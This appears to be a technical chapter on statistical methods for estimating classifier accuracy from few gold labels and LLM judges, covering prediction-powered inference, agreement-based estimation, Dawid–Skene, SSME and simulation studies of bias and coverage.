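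A project can use the same variance formulas to decide how many gold labels to collect. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive sample-size formulas from them and provide software that applies them. Their rule of thumb is that a proxy with correlation ρ cuts the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 saves about half the labels, and one of 0.95 saves about 90%.

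The full calculation starts from the smallest difference Δ that the project needs to detect. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting it, let S = Δ / (1.96 + 0.84). The labelled-only test needs θ(1 − θ)/S² labels. With a very large pool, PPI++ needs (1 − ρ²) times as many. With a pool of N documents, n has to be large enough that

[θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − ρ²N/(n + N)] ≤ S².

Suppose a team expects its classifier to be right 80% of the time and wants to show that it is more than 70% accurate. Δ is then 0.10, and the labelled-only test needs 126 labels. With the judge from the running example and a pool of 1,000 documents, 87 labels are enough.

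The planner can estimate ρ² before any labelling by guessing the accuracy and the two rates s and t. The result is sensitive to t, the rate people know least about. A pilot study of 50 labels would contain about ten wrong answers. If the judge recognised seven of them, the Wilson interval for t would run from 40% to 89%, and the saving in labels would be 11% at the low end and 52% at the high end. A cautious planner would use a value of t well below the pilot's estimate and add some labels to make up for having to estimate the weight.

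Chen and colleagues also cover comparing two classifiers on the same documents, as when a project chooses between two prompts. Y becomes the difference between the two classifiers' correctness, and F becomes the difference between the proxy's verdicts on them. The saving depends on the correlation between these differences, which can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either classifier alone. In a two-class task, only the documents on which the classifiers disagree matter, since exactly one classifier is right on each. If the classifiers are about equally accurate and the judge picks the right one in a share a of these documents, regardless of which classifier is right, the correlation is 2a − 1. A judge that is right on 80% of these documents saves 36% of the labels, and one that is right on 60% saves 4%. The documents on which classifiers disagree are often the hard ones,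 so a judge's accuracy on the whole pool can be a poor guide to the saving.

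## Theory of inferring accuracy from agreement between classifiers

We can measure how often several classifiers agree on the same documents without any gold labels. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) give the intuition that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree. Agreement rates alone determine every classifier's accuracy under strong assumptions, but determine almost nothing without them, so most of the theory concerns what to assume in place of labels.

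### Three classifiers and three agreement rates

The simplest case has two equally common classes and classifiers that are equally accurate on both. It also needs conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one classifier's error says nothing about another's. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so classifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree at the rate

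A₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), or equivalently 2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1).

One agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies. But a third classifier adds two more rates and only one more unknown, which makes three equations for three accuracies. Multiplying the two equations that involve classifier 1 and dividing by the third gives

(2a₁ − 1)² = (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1).

Suppose the agreement rates are 0.74 for classifiers 1 and 2, 0.66 for 1 and 3, and 0.62 for 2 and 3. Then (2a₁ − 1)² is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, or 0.64, so 2a₁ − 1 is 0.8 and a₁ is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for classifier 2 and 0.7 for classifier 3.

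The square root could also be negative, which would make the accuracies 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Classifiers with these accuracies agree exactly as often as classifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so choosing between the two solutions requires a few gold labels. If classifier 1 is either 90% or 10% accurate, checking whether it gets most of five labelled documents right identifies the correct solution 99% of the time.

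The method looks efficient. With 1,000 unlabelled documents, the standard errors of the three accuracy estimates are 2.5, 2.1 and 1.9 points. Measuring the accuracies with the same precision from gold labels alone would take about 145, 350 and 610 labels respectively.

### Classes of unequal size

If 95% of comments are harmless, two useless programs that call everything harmless agree all the time, so raw agreement is a poor guide when classes are unbalanced. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use covariances instead. The covariance of two classifiers is the rate at which both flag the same comment, minus the rate expected if their flags were unrelated. If q is the true share of toxic comments and J is a classifier's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, then under conditional independence

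covariance of classifiers 1 and 2 = q(1 − q) J₁J₂.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by J, which is zero for a useless classifier. The covariance formula is again a product with one factor per classifier, so three covariances determine each J up to the common factor √(q(1 − q)). The three-way measure, the average product of the three classifiers' deviations from their own flag rates, equals q(1 − q)(1 − 2q) J₁J₂J₃, and comparing it with the covariances gives q. If a classifier flags a share f of all comments, its sensitivity is f + (1 − q)J and its specificity is 1 − f + qJ. In the confusion table for toxic comments, f was 25%, q was 20% and J was 0.75, which gives the table's sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90%.

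Jaffe and colleagues proved that these estimates approach the true values as the pool grows, with errors that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of its size. They rule out the mirror image by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than chance. Knowing that toxic comments are the minority would also rule it out, because the mirror image swaps the names of the classes. With more than two classes, their method recovers each class's share and how often each classifier labels that class correctly, but not which wrong class a classifier assigns when it makes an error.

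Other information can replace a third classifier. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) adapts the Hui–Walter method from epidemiology, which applies the same tests to several populations. Running two classifiers on two pools with different shares of toxic comments gives six independent frequencies. These are enough to estimate six unknowns, which are each classifier's sensitivity and specificity and each pool's share of toxic comments. This works only if the classifiers' sensitivities and specificities are the same in both pools. Platanios and colleagues use logical constraints between classes. If a document can belong to only one class but two classifiers assign it to different ones, at least one of them must be wrong.

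### When classifiers share mistakes

All of this depends on conditional independence, and language models trained on similar data are unlikely to satisfy it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one would be expected under independence.

Suppose that in the example above classifiers 1 and 2 are still 90% and 80% accurate, but both are wrong on 7% of documents instead of the 2% that independence implies. Their agreement rate rises from 74% to 84%, while their agreement rates with classifier 3 stay the same. The formula now gives accuracies of about 0.98, 0.86 and 0.67. It overestimates the accuracy of the two classifiers that share mistakes and slightly underestimates that of the third. A larger pool would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

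The agreement rates among three classifiers cannot show that an assumption is false, because three accuracies can fit the three rates perfectly. A fourth classifier allows a partial check, because there are then six rates for four accuracies. Under the same assumptions, the products (2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₃₄ − 1), (2A₁₃ − 1)(2A₂₄ − 1) and (2A₁₄ − 1)(2A₂₃ − 1) should be equal. If they differ by more than sampling error, at least one assumption is false.

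But passing the check does not prove independence. Suppose every classifier is right on the easy half of the documents, and on the hard half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each then has a true accuracy of 80%, and every pair agrees on 76% of documents. The three products are equal, but the formula estimates each classifier's accuracy at 86%. The errors are correlated, even though no classifier copied another, because they all occur on the hard documents. Most classifiers probably have such hard documents in common on most tasks.

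Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) show in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without independence or an assumption to replace it, the true share of toxic comments could be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever votes the models produce. The votes could be unrelated to the truth, as they would be if the models all reacted to swear words and swearing had nothing to do with toxicity. Assuming that toxic comments receive at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because both could still receive equally many. Any method that always returns an interval, and whose 95% intervals are valid in all these cases, must return the whole range from 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

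As a remedy, they propose outside evidence about error rates, which can come from gold labels. If a classifier flags a share f of comments, with sensitivity of at least s and specificity of at least t, the true share of toxic comments lies between (f + t − 1)/t and f/s. If it flags 25% of comments, with sensitivity of at least 80% and specificity of at least 85%, the range is 12% to 31%. This range is wide, but it holds however strongly the models' errors depend on each other.

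### Majority vote as a stand-in for the truth

The most common way to use agreement, which is also simpler, is to treat the classifiers' majority vote as each document's true label and score every classifier against it. In the independent example, the majority vote is right 90.2% of the time. A classifier disagrees with the vote only when the other two both oppose it, which happens on 11% of documents for classifier 1, 15% for classifier 2 and 23% for classifier 3.

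| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Independent errors: agreement formula | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Independent errors: majority vote | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| Errors shared by 1 and 2: agreement formula | 98% | 86% | 67% |
| Errors shared by 1 and 2: majority vote | 94% | 90% | 72% |

Even with independent errors, the vote reduces the true gap of 20 points between the best and worst classifier to 12. A formula in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) explains the error. For two classes,

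true accuracy − agreement with the vote = (error rate of the vote) − 2 × (share of documents that both get wrong).

Scoring against the vote therefore overestimates the accuracy of a classifier that is wrong on more than half of the vote's mistakes. In a panel with an odd number of members, more than half of the members are wrong whenever the vote is wrong, so their average score against the vote is higher than their true average accuracy, unless the vote is never wrong. In the table, the true average is 80% and the average score against the vote is 84% or 85%.

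*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) partly relies on this method to compare 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort at judging whether 600 answers are correct. Where at least 90% of the combinations agreed, the researchers took their verdict as the true label, and they labeled the other 47 answers by hand. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 answers, so each was guaranteed an accuracy of at least 71.5%. The judges could see the verified correct answer, which makes shared mistakes less likely than in an ordinary classification task, but any mistake shared by at least 90% of the combinations would have counted as correct.

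A natural improvement is to give better classifiers more weight. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, give the best weight under conditional independence as

log [ st / ((1 − s)(1 − t)) ],

where s and t are the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. For the accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% the weights are 4.39, 2.77 and 1.69. The two weaker classifiers together have a weight of 4.46, so they narrowly outvote the strongest, and the weighted vote gives the same labels as the simple one. The result of the vote also hides how close it was. When classifier 1 opposes the other two, the chance that it is right is 49%, but the evaluation counts it as simply wrong.

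### The Dawid–Skene model

The model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 keeps these probabilities. It treats the true label of each document as unknown and describes each classifier by a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each true class. The likelihood of the outputs for one document is

sum over classes i of [ share of class i × product over classifiers of P(classifier's output | true class i) ].

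The product is where conditional independence enters. Fitting the model means finding the class shares and confusion matrices that make all the observed outputs most likely. There is no direct solution, because the confusion matrices would be easy to compute from the true labels and the true labels easy to guess from the confusion matrices, but both are unknown. The expectation-maximisation algorithm, or EM, alternates between the two:

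1. Start from a rough guess at the labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the current guesses as the truth, and compute the class shares and each classifier's confusion matrix from them. This is the maximisation step.
3. Use those figures to compute the probability of each class for every document, by multiplying as in the formula above and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the expectation step.
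4. Return to step 2, but count each document fractionally, in proportion to these probabilities. Stop when the figures no longer change.

*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) sets out these updates for the case where the annotators are classifiers. For the three independent classifiers, with a very large pool, the majority vote first gives estimated accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%. Under these estimates, the majority has a 70% chance of being right when classifier 1 opposes the other two. Counting fractionally then changes the estimates to 88%, 82% and 72%. After four rounds they are 88%, 81% and 70%, and they slowly approach the true values with further rounds. The evaluator can include gold labels by fixing the probabilities of the labelled documents at 0 or 1.

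The algorithm improves the likelihood in every round, but it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours without being the best overall. Jaffe and colleagues suggest starting it from their covariance estimates to reduce this risk. The mirror-image solution has the same likelihood, but starting from the majority vote normally avoids it. There can also be too many unknowns to estimate. A confusion matrix for 77 kinds of request has 77 × 76, or 5,852, free entries per classifier, far more than a pool of 1,000 documents can determine.

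Dawid–Skene fails like the agreement formula when classifiers share errors. In the example where classifiers 1 and 2 make some of the same mistakes, its best solution without gold labels again gives accuracies of 98%, 86% and 67%. This solution exactly reproduces the frequency of every combination of votes, so a good fit is no evidence that the accuracies are right.

Some extensions add links between classifiers that depend on each other. Snorkel and FlyingSquid, two systems for combining cheap labels, use a model equivalent to Dawid–Skene with optional links. When Shanmugam and colleagues used a standard method to find the links in their own sets of classifiers, it linked every pair. With that many links the model was difficult to fit, so they used plain Dawid–Skene instead. These extensions suit panels in which only a few members depend on each other.

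The assumption of fixed classes can also be wrong. *AGORA* (2026) analyses judges that rate items on a scale when the quality being rated is continuous. In that case, Dawid–Skene's error stays above some minimum however many items there are, and a simple average of the ratings can remain more accurate. Toxicity is arguably a matter of degree too, even when the labels are only yes or no.

### How independence can reverse a verdict

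Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which assuming independence produces almost the opposite of the correct probability, even though every judge's error rates are known exactly. They use an Ising model, which gives each pair of judges a number, called a coupling, that raises or lowers the chance that both flag the same comment.

The table shows the calculations for one of their two examples, with toxic and harmless comments equally common. In the original example, judges 1 and 3 are worse than chance. Here their votes are reversed, which makes all three judges better than chance without changing the probabilities of the labels.

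| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 flags | 67% | 1.0% |
| Judge 2 flags | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Judge 3 flags | 52% | 1.9% |
| Judges 2 and 3 flag but judge 1 does not, if independent | 1.08% | 0.048% |
| Judges 2 and 3 flag but judge 1 does not, in reality | 0.012% | 0.39% |

Suppose judges 2 and 3 flag a comment and judge 1 does not. If we multiply the judges' separate error rates, this pattern appears 22 times as likely for a toxic comment as for a harmless one, which gives a 96% probability that the comment is toxic. The pattern is actually 32 times as likely for a harmless comment, and the probability is 3%. When a comment is toxic and judge 2 flags it, judge 1 also flags it 98% of the time, so judge 1's failure to flag this comment is strong evidence that judge 2 made a mistake. A method that considers each judge separately ignores this dependence, and would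 lower its estimate of judge 1's accuracy because of a correct verdict.

The pattern occurs on only about one comment in 500, and assuming independence raises the overall error rate of the inferred labels by just 0.2 percentage points, from 15.7% to 15.9%. The example shows that a stated probability of 96% can be badly wrong, but does not show that such cases are common.

Their theorems describe a more serious failure, which adding judges does not fix. One theorem assumes a model in which each judge is better than chance, but the judges tend to vote together on toxic comments, and on some of these comments most of them are wrong. If half of all comments are toxic and most of these judges are wrong on a tenth of the toxic ones, the error rate of a method that assumes independence approaches 5% as the number of judges grows, and its confidence in its mistakes keeps increasing. The best possible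 method's error rate approaches zero, because harmless comments divide the judges more evenly in this model, so a lopsided vote in either direction indicates a toxic comment. Votes on real panels may not differ in this way between toxic and harmless comments.

Fitting the couplings from unlabelled votes also requires a fairly large panel. When the couplings can differ between the two classes, the model for three judges has 13 parameters, but the eight possible combinations of votes supply only seven independent frequencies. Five judges is the smallest panel with as many frequencies as parameters, 31 of each. With fewer judges, the votes alone cannot determine the model, however many documents there are.

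### SSME, step by step

Yes-or-no votes contain little information, and the classifiers' scores contain more. Dawid–Skene treats a classifier that gives "toxic" a probability of 51% the same as one that gives it 99%. SSME, the method of Shanmugam and colleagues, uses the full probabilities and any available gold labels. It models the scores of all the classifiers jointly instead of multiplying their separate probabilities.

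**Transforming the scores.** Probabilities are hard to model directly because they are limited to the range 0 to 1, and smooth curves fitted to them tend to be wrong near the edges, where confident scores lie. SSME therefore divides the probability of each class by that of the last class and takes the logarithm. With two classes this gives one number, log(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. With K classes, each classifier supplies K − 1 numbers. SSME joins the numbers from all the classifiers into one vector, so with three classifiers and two classes, each document becomes a point in three-dimensional space.

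SSME estimates one density per class, meaning a function that is high where documents of that class are common. It uses a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell-shaped bump on each document's point and adds up the bumps. This method doesn't assume that the points form a particular shape. If two classifiers are near copies, their scores lie close to a diagonal line, and the density reflects this, so the second copy adds almost no evidence. Dawid–Skene would count the second copy in full. For example, if two identical classifiers with an accuracy of 80% both flag a comment, Dawid–Skene would give the comment a 94% chance of being toxic, when the correct figure is 80%.

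**Fitting both samples together.** Most documents have no gold label, so SSME cannot know in advance which density each bump belongs to. It solves this with EM, as Dawid–Skene does. Labelled documents always count entirely towards their gold class. Each unlabelled document starts with a class drawn at random, using the average of the classifiers' probabilities. SSME then estimates the densities and class shares, recomputes each unlabelled document's class probabilities from them, and repeats this 1,000 times. Suppose 20% of comments are toxic, and at some point in the space the toxic density is 0.06 and the harmless density is 0.02. A comment at that point has a probability of being toxic of

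0.2 × 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 43%.

If the bumps have the same width in every class, each round sets an unlabelled document's class probabilities to a weighted average of those of all documents, with the most weight on documents whose scores are similar to its own. Information from the gold labels thus spreads gradually from each labelled document to its neighbours.

**Sampling labels.** The fitted model gives class probabilities, but measures such as AUC and calibration error are usually computed from definite labels. SSME therefore draws a label for each unlabelled document according to that document's probabilities and keeps the existing gold labels. It computes the measure on the completed dataset, repeats this 500 times and averages the results. The comment above would be labelled toxic in about 43% of the draws. This method can estimate any measure that compares scores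 with labels, including measures for a subgroup. Because every document has a label in each draw, calibration error computed on 1,000 documents with ten bins uses about 100 documents per bin.

SSME can still overestimate accuracy when classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose all the classifiers confidently label a kind of veiled insult as harmless, and these insults make up 5% of comments. Their scores are the same as those of harmless comments, so SSME starts by treating them as harmless. Only gold labels on some of these insults can correct this, and there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 20 comments contains none. The estimated accuracy would then be too high for every classifier. Instead of independence, SSME assumes that documents with similar scores tend to have similar labels, and that the labelled set includes examples of the exceptions. This assumption held reasonably well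 on the two-class tasks that Shanmugam and colleagues tried, where SSME's accuracy estimates with 20 labels were off by about 1.5 points on average.

### The error bound for SSME

Shanmugam and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error in a simplified setting with two equally common classes and d classifiers. Within each class, each classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of different classifiers are independent. The separation c_k is the distance between classifier k's average scores in the two classes. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(c_k/2) and its AUC is Φ(c_k/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a separation of 1.68 and an AUC of 0.88.

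The theorem covers a simpler algorithm than SSME. It first finds the two clusters of documents using only the unlabelled pool, and then uses the gold labels to decide which cluster is which class. If the pool is large enough, then with probability 1 − η the error in the estimated accuracy is at most

Φ(c_k/2) − Φ((c_k − ε)/2),

and the error in the AUC has the same form with √2 in place of 2. Here ε is the error in the estimated separations. Up to a constant factor, it is at most

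(1/η) × [ √(d / (C²N)) + C exp(−½ n C² B²) ],

where n is the number of gold labels, N is the size of the pool, and C² is the sum of the squared separations of all the classifiers. B is a correction that approaches 1 as the pool grows. The constant is unknown, so the bound cannot say how many points an estimate is off by. It is useful for seeing what the error depends on.

The first term is the error in locating the clusters. It shrinks with the square root of the number of unlabelled documents, so four times as many documents halve it. The second term is the risk of swapping the two classes, which gives the mirror-image solution, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of gold labels. For two classifiers with an accuracy of 80% and B close to 1, the exponential is below one in a million with five labels. Gold labels have hardly any other use in this theory because it assumes that the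 shape of each cluster is known in advance. In practice the shape is unknown, so labels are also needed to learn which scores go with which class.

Better classifiers increase C, which makes ε smaller, and they also reduce the error that a given ε allows. An ε of 0.1 allows an error of 1.4 points for a classifier that is right 80% of the time, but only 0.5 points for one that is right 95% of the time.

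An extra classifier raises d by one and C² by the square of its own separation, so the first term falls only if that square is larger than the average for the existing classifiers. Adding a classifier as good as the others leaves the term unchanged. An appendix to the paper gives a different condition, that the new C must exceed √(d + 1), but this only makes the ratio d/C² less than one, not necessarily smaller than before.

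The extra classifier can still be useful. The bound limits the combined error for all the classifiers, and if that error stays the same as classifiers are added, the typical error for each one falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. A classifier that merely copies another makes the bound worse, because it adds a dimension but no new information.

The theorem assumes independent, normally distributed scores, but SSME does not, since its densities can take any shape and allow for any dependence. Shanmugam and colleagues needed that flexibility because the average correlation between classifiers on their five two-class tasks ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. The theorem therefore shows why the approach can work but doesn't guarantee that it will work for a particular project. The flexibility also requires more data, because kernel density estimates need many more documents as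 the number of dimensions grows. Three classifiers need only three dimensions on a two-class task, but they would need 228 to sort bank messages into 77 kinds of request, far too many for a pool of 1,000 documents.

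## Simulation studies, where the true answer is known

Most of the guarantees for these methods apply to large samples, but people need the methods for small ones, where a simulation can test them. The researcher picks a true accuracy and a judge's error rates, generates artificial labels from them, and applies each method to the labels. After 1,000 repetitions, the average error is the method's bias, and the share of intervals that contain the true value is its coverage. A valid 95% interval has a coverage of 95%. The measured coverage would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so chance could explain 94% but not 90%.

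A simulation can't show whether real models behave like the simulated ones, which matters more for some methods than for others. With one judge, right-or-wrong verdicts and a random labelled set, three numbers are enough to simulate any judge, however strange its mistakes: the classifier's accuracy θ and the rates s and t at which the judge recognises right and wrong answers. A simulation can cover all plausible values of these numbers, but it can't show which values apply to a project or whether the project's labels really are a random sample. Methods that combine several answers per document also need assumptions about how the errors depend on each other, and simulations usually generate their data under those same assumptions.

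### Corrections with 20 to 200 labels

Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 documents, of which 20, 100 or 200 had gold labels. The true share of right answers ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge recognised right and wrong answers 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. They ran each setting 1,000 times and computed 90% intervals. The efficient estimator in their comparison replaces each of the judge's verdicts with the share of right answers among the labelled documents that received the same verdict.

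| Method | Bias | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected average | Large unless the true share is near 50% | Far below 90% in most settings | Misleadingly narrow |
| Rogan–Gladen | Considerable with 20 labels | Above 90% when labels are few and the judge is weak | 3 to 15 times that of PPI++ |
| PPI | Near zero | About 90% | Wider than PPI++ |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | Near zero | About 90% | Narrowest, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI |
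| Maximum likelihood | Near zero | Closest to 90% | Slightly wider than PPI++ |

For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the weakest judge gives an uncorrected average of 58%, with an interval of less than two points on either side.

The comparison omits the estimate from labelled data alone, which is an important baseline because these judges are so poor. For a classifier that is right half the time, the formula gives 100 labels an effective sample size of about 152 with the best of these judges and 104 with the worst. With the weakest judges, PPI++ therefore outperforms the other methods mainly because it gives the judge's output little weight.

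Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. In each of 1,000 runs, they used a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of chatbots, as the labelled set. The methods ranked as in the simulation. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. PPI++ intervals had close to the right coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. A textbook 90% interval from the same labels alone would be 23 to 26 points wide, so these judges probably added little or nothing.

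### Fewer labels, and fewer mistakes among them

Arawjo tested smaller labelled sets for evalstats, a software package that applies PPI to common statistical tests. He ran each of nine tests on 2,046 simulated scenarios with no true difference between the groups, under many combinations of judge bias, judge noise and sample size. With randomly chosen labels, the corrected tests found a false difference about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. The package gives no result for fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 per condition. The package also shrinks the weight on the judge and accounts for the sampling error in that weight, which the usual PPI++ formula leaves out.

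Tests on uncorrected judge labels did much worse. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers often call values above 0.8 "almost perfect". With a judge whose κ was 0.81, the tests could still find a difference between groups where none existed about 37% of the time, because the judge's remaining errors favoured one group.

The PPI interval is too narrow when the judge matches all 20 gold labels. For this case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary documents to each condition, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. The estimated bias stays at zero, but its interval widens from zero width to about ±13 points, which is more believable for 20 labels.

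The rate t is especially uncertain because only the classifier's mistakes give information about it. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the standard error of t is about 20 points with 25 labels and still 10 points with 100. If the classifier is right 95% of the time, there is a 28% chance that 25 labels include no mistakes, which leaves no data for estimating t.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, examined what this costs in a pass-or-fail decision, such as whether a classifier's error rate is below 30%. Their test works as follows:

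1. Estimate the judge's error rates from the labelled set.
2. Work out how many answers the judge would flag as wrong if the classifier's error rate were exactly at the limit.
3. Pass the classifier only if the judge flags clearly fewer answers than that in the pool, with a margin that allows for the uncertainty in both steps.

The judge from the earlier example recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, so it would flag 28% of answers at an error rate of 30%. With 100 gold labels and 10,000 judge labels, the margin is 6.4 points, so the flagged share must be below 21.6% for the classifier to pass. If the classifier's true error rate is 20%, the judge flags 22% of its answers on average, and it passes in only about 46% of trials. A test on the 100 gold labels alone would pass it about 73% of the time, and PPI++ about 89%. If someone knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin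 would be less than one point and the classifier would almost always pass.

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a limit of 25%. All the tests kept wrong approvals near the intended 5%. Their own test did better than the test using only human labels when the judge was good, but not otherwise. PPI usually did better than both, and every practical method did much worse than the test with known error rates. Their 5% guarantee is approximate because the theorem includes a remainder that shrinks with the square root of the number of right and wrong answers in the labelled set. They warn that the guarantee may fail for extremely small labelled sets or very rare errors.

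### Restricting the judge's error rates

Much of the uncertainty comes from the judge's error rates, so even rough limits on them should help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to impose such limits. The method fits θ, s and t jointly to the labelled set and the pool, but keeps each of s and t within a 75% credible interval calculated from the labelled set. In the earlier set of 50 labels, the judge recognised six of the classifier's eight mistakes, so the fit would restrict t to between 53% and 86%.

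On synthetic data, this method's squared error was equal to or lower than that of PPI++ and the efficient estimator. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it was up to about 9% lower, equivalent to having about 10% more labels, with the largest gains when labels were fewest. A second version groups documents by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately. It reduced squared error by up to about 30%, equivalent to having about 40% more labels, presumably because the judge's confidence adds information to its verdict.

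In exchange, the method introduces some bias. A 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, so at least one of the two intervals will miss in roughly 44% of projects. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that never goes away, while methods without such limits keep improving as labels accumulate. Limits calculated from the labels avoid the worst of this bias because they narrow around the true rates as the labelled set grows. But the theory does not cover using the same labels for both the limits and the fit, and the reported gains are in squared error, not coverage. The method is therefore a reasonable way to get a single estimate from a few dozen labels, but there is no comparable evidence for an interval around that estimate.

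### When the judge's error rates change

Reusing error rates from an earlier labelled set reduces the number of new labels needed. Rogan–Gladen allows this if s and t stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they change. Its simulations compared two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, using gold labels for only one of them to correct both. When the judge was right 65% of the time on one model's answers and 80% on the other's, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals had lower coverage. PPI++, with gold labels for both models, had coverage close to 95%.

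The error in the corrected accuracy is

[θ × (change in s) − (1 − θ) × (change in t)] / (s + t − 1),

where s and t in the denominator are the old rates. A weak judge makes the denominator small and magnifies any change. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, a change in s does four times as much damage as an equal change in t.

Fiedler found an extreme case in biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a public multiple-choice benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning without the final answer. It marked 99% of Qwen 2.5 7B's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting Gemma's score with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers gave an estimated accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%. Gemma was therefore estimated to be 33 percentage points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points, when it was actually 5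 points more accurate.

PPI++ got the direction of the lead right but estimated its size at about 14 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value. All four intervals used labels from the same random third of the questions, so one unrepresentative sample is a likely explanation.

Fiedler recommends estimating s + t − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the estimates clearly differ. This check would have detected the problem in the biology case. But on mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, it showed no clear difference in s + t − 1, and the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

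A single classifier has the same problem when its labelled set comes from last year or from another website. The table shows the average result in the running example when classifier accuracy was 80%, s was 90% and t was 70% in the labelled set, but the pool is different.

| What is different in the pool | True accuracy | Labelled-only | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
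| s is 85% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| The classifier is right less often | 60% | 80% | 60% | 68% | 73% |
| Both | 60% | 80% | 55% | 65% | 72% |

PPI++ gives the judge a weight of only 0.56 here, so its estimate moves less than PPI's when the judge's verdicts change. This makes it more accurate than PPI if the judge has changed, but less accurate if the classifier has. Rogan–Gladen fully corrects for a less accurate classifier but does worst of the estimators when the judge has changed. A drop in the judge's pass rate doesn't show which of the two has changed. The intervals don't show that anything has changed either, because their formulas assume that s and t, or the whole population, stayed the same. Collecting a few dozen fresh labels from the pool would help more than choosing between estimators.

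### Asking one model ten times

Projects sometimes ask the same model about each document repeatedly to get more information without more gold labels. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) collected 52,500 such judgments from seven open models, with ten per item. On the half of their data with equal numbers of positive and negative items, repeated answers about the same item had correlations of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten answers carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and twenty would have carried little more.

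The standard model for such data, a relative of Dawid–Skene, assumes that the number of "yes" answers for each item follows one binomial distribution for truly positive items and another for truly negative ones. Correlated answers produce many counts of zero and ten, which the binomial model fits by estimating a low error rate for the language model. In all 42 combinations of language model, prompt and dataset, the binomial model's 95% interval for the rate of wrong "yes" answers did not contain the rate measured with human labels.

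Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial model instead. It gives each item its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution around the average for the item's true class. This adds one parameter, the correlation between two answers about the same item. Estimating it generally takes at least five answers per item, and is impossible if repeated answers are always identical.

The simulation had 250 items with ten answers each. The simulated model wrongly accepted 15% of negative items and wrongly rejected 10% of positive ones, so the two error rates added up to 25 percentage points. The table shows the bias in the estimated total and the coverage of its 95% interval.

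| Correlation between answers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial: bias in points | −0.2 | −2.1 | −8.7 | −16.8 | −21.7 |
| Binomial: coverage | 96% | 59% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial: bias in points | −0.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −10.0 | −18.7 |
| Beta-binomial: coverage | 96% | 95% | 88% | 56% | 36% |

The new model helps most at moderate correlations, but it too fails when correlations are above 0.7, as they were for six of the seven real models with the standard prompt. A Bayesian version did better on the real data. On the balanced half, its intervals for the rate of wrong "yes" answers contained the measured rate 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 percentage points wide.

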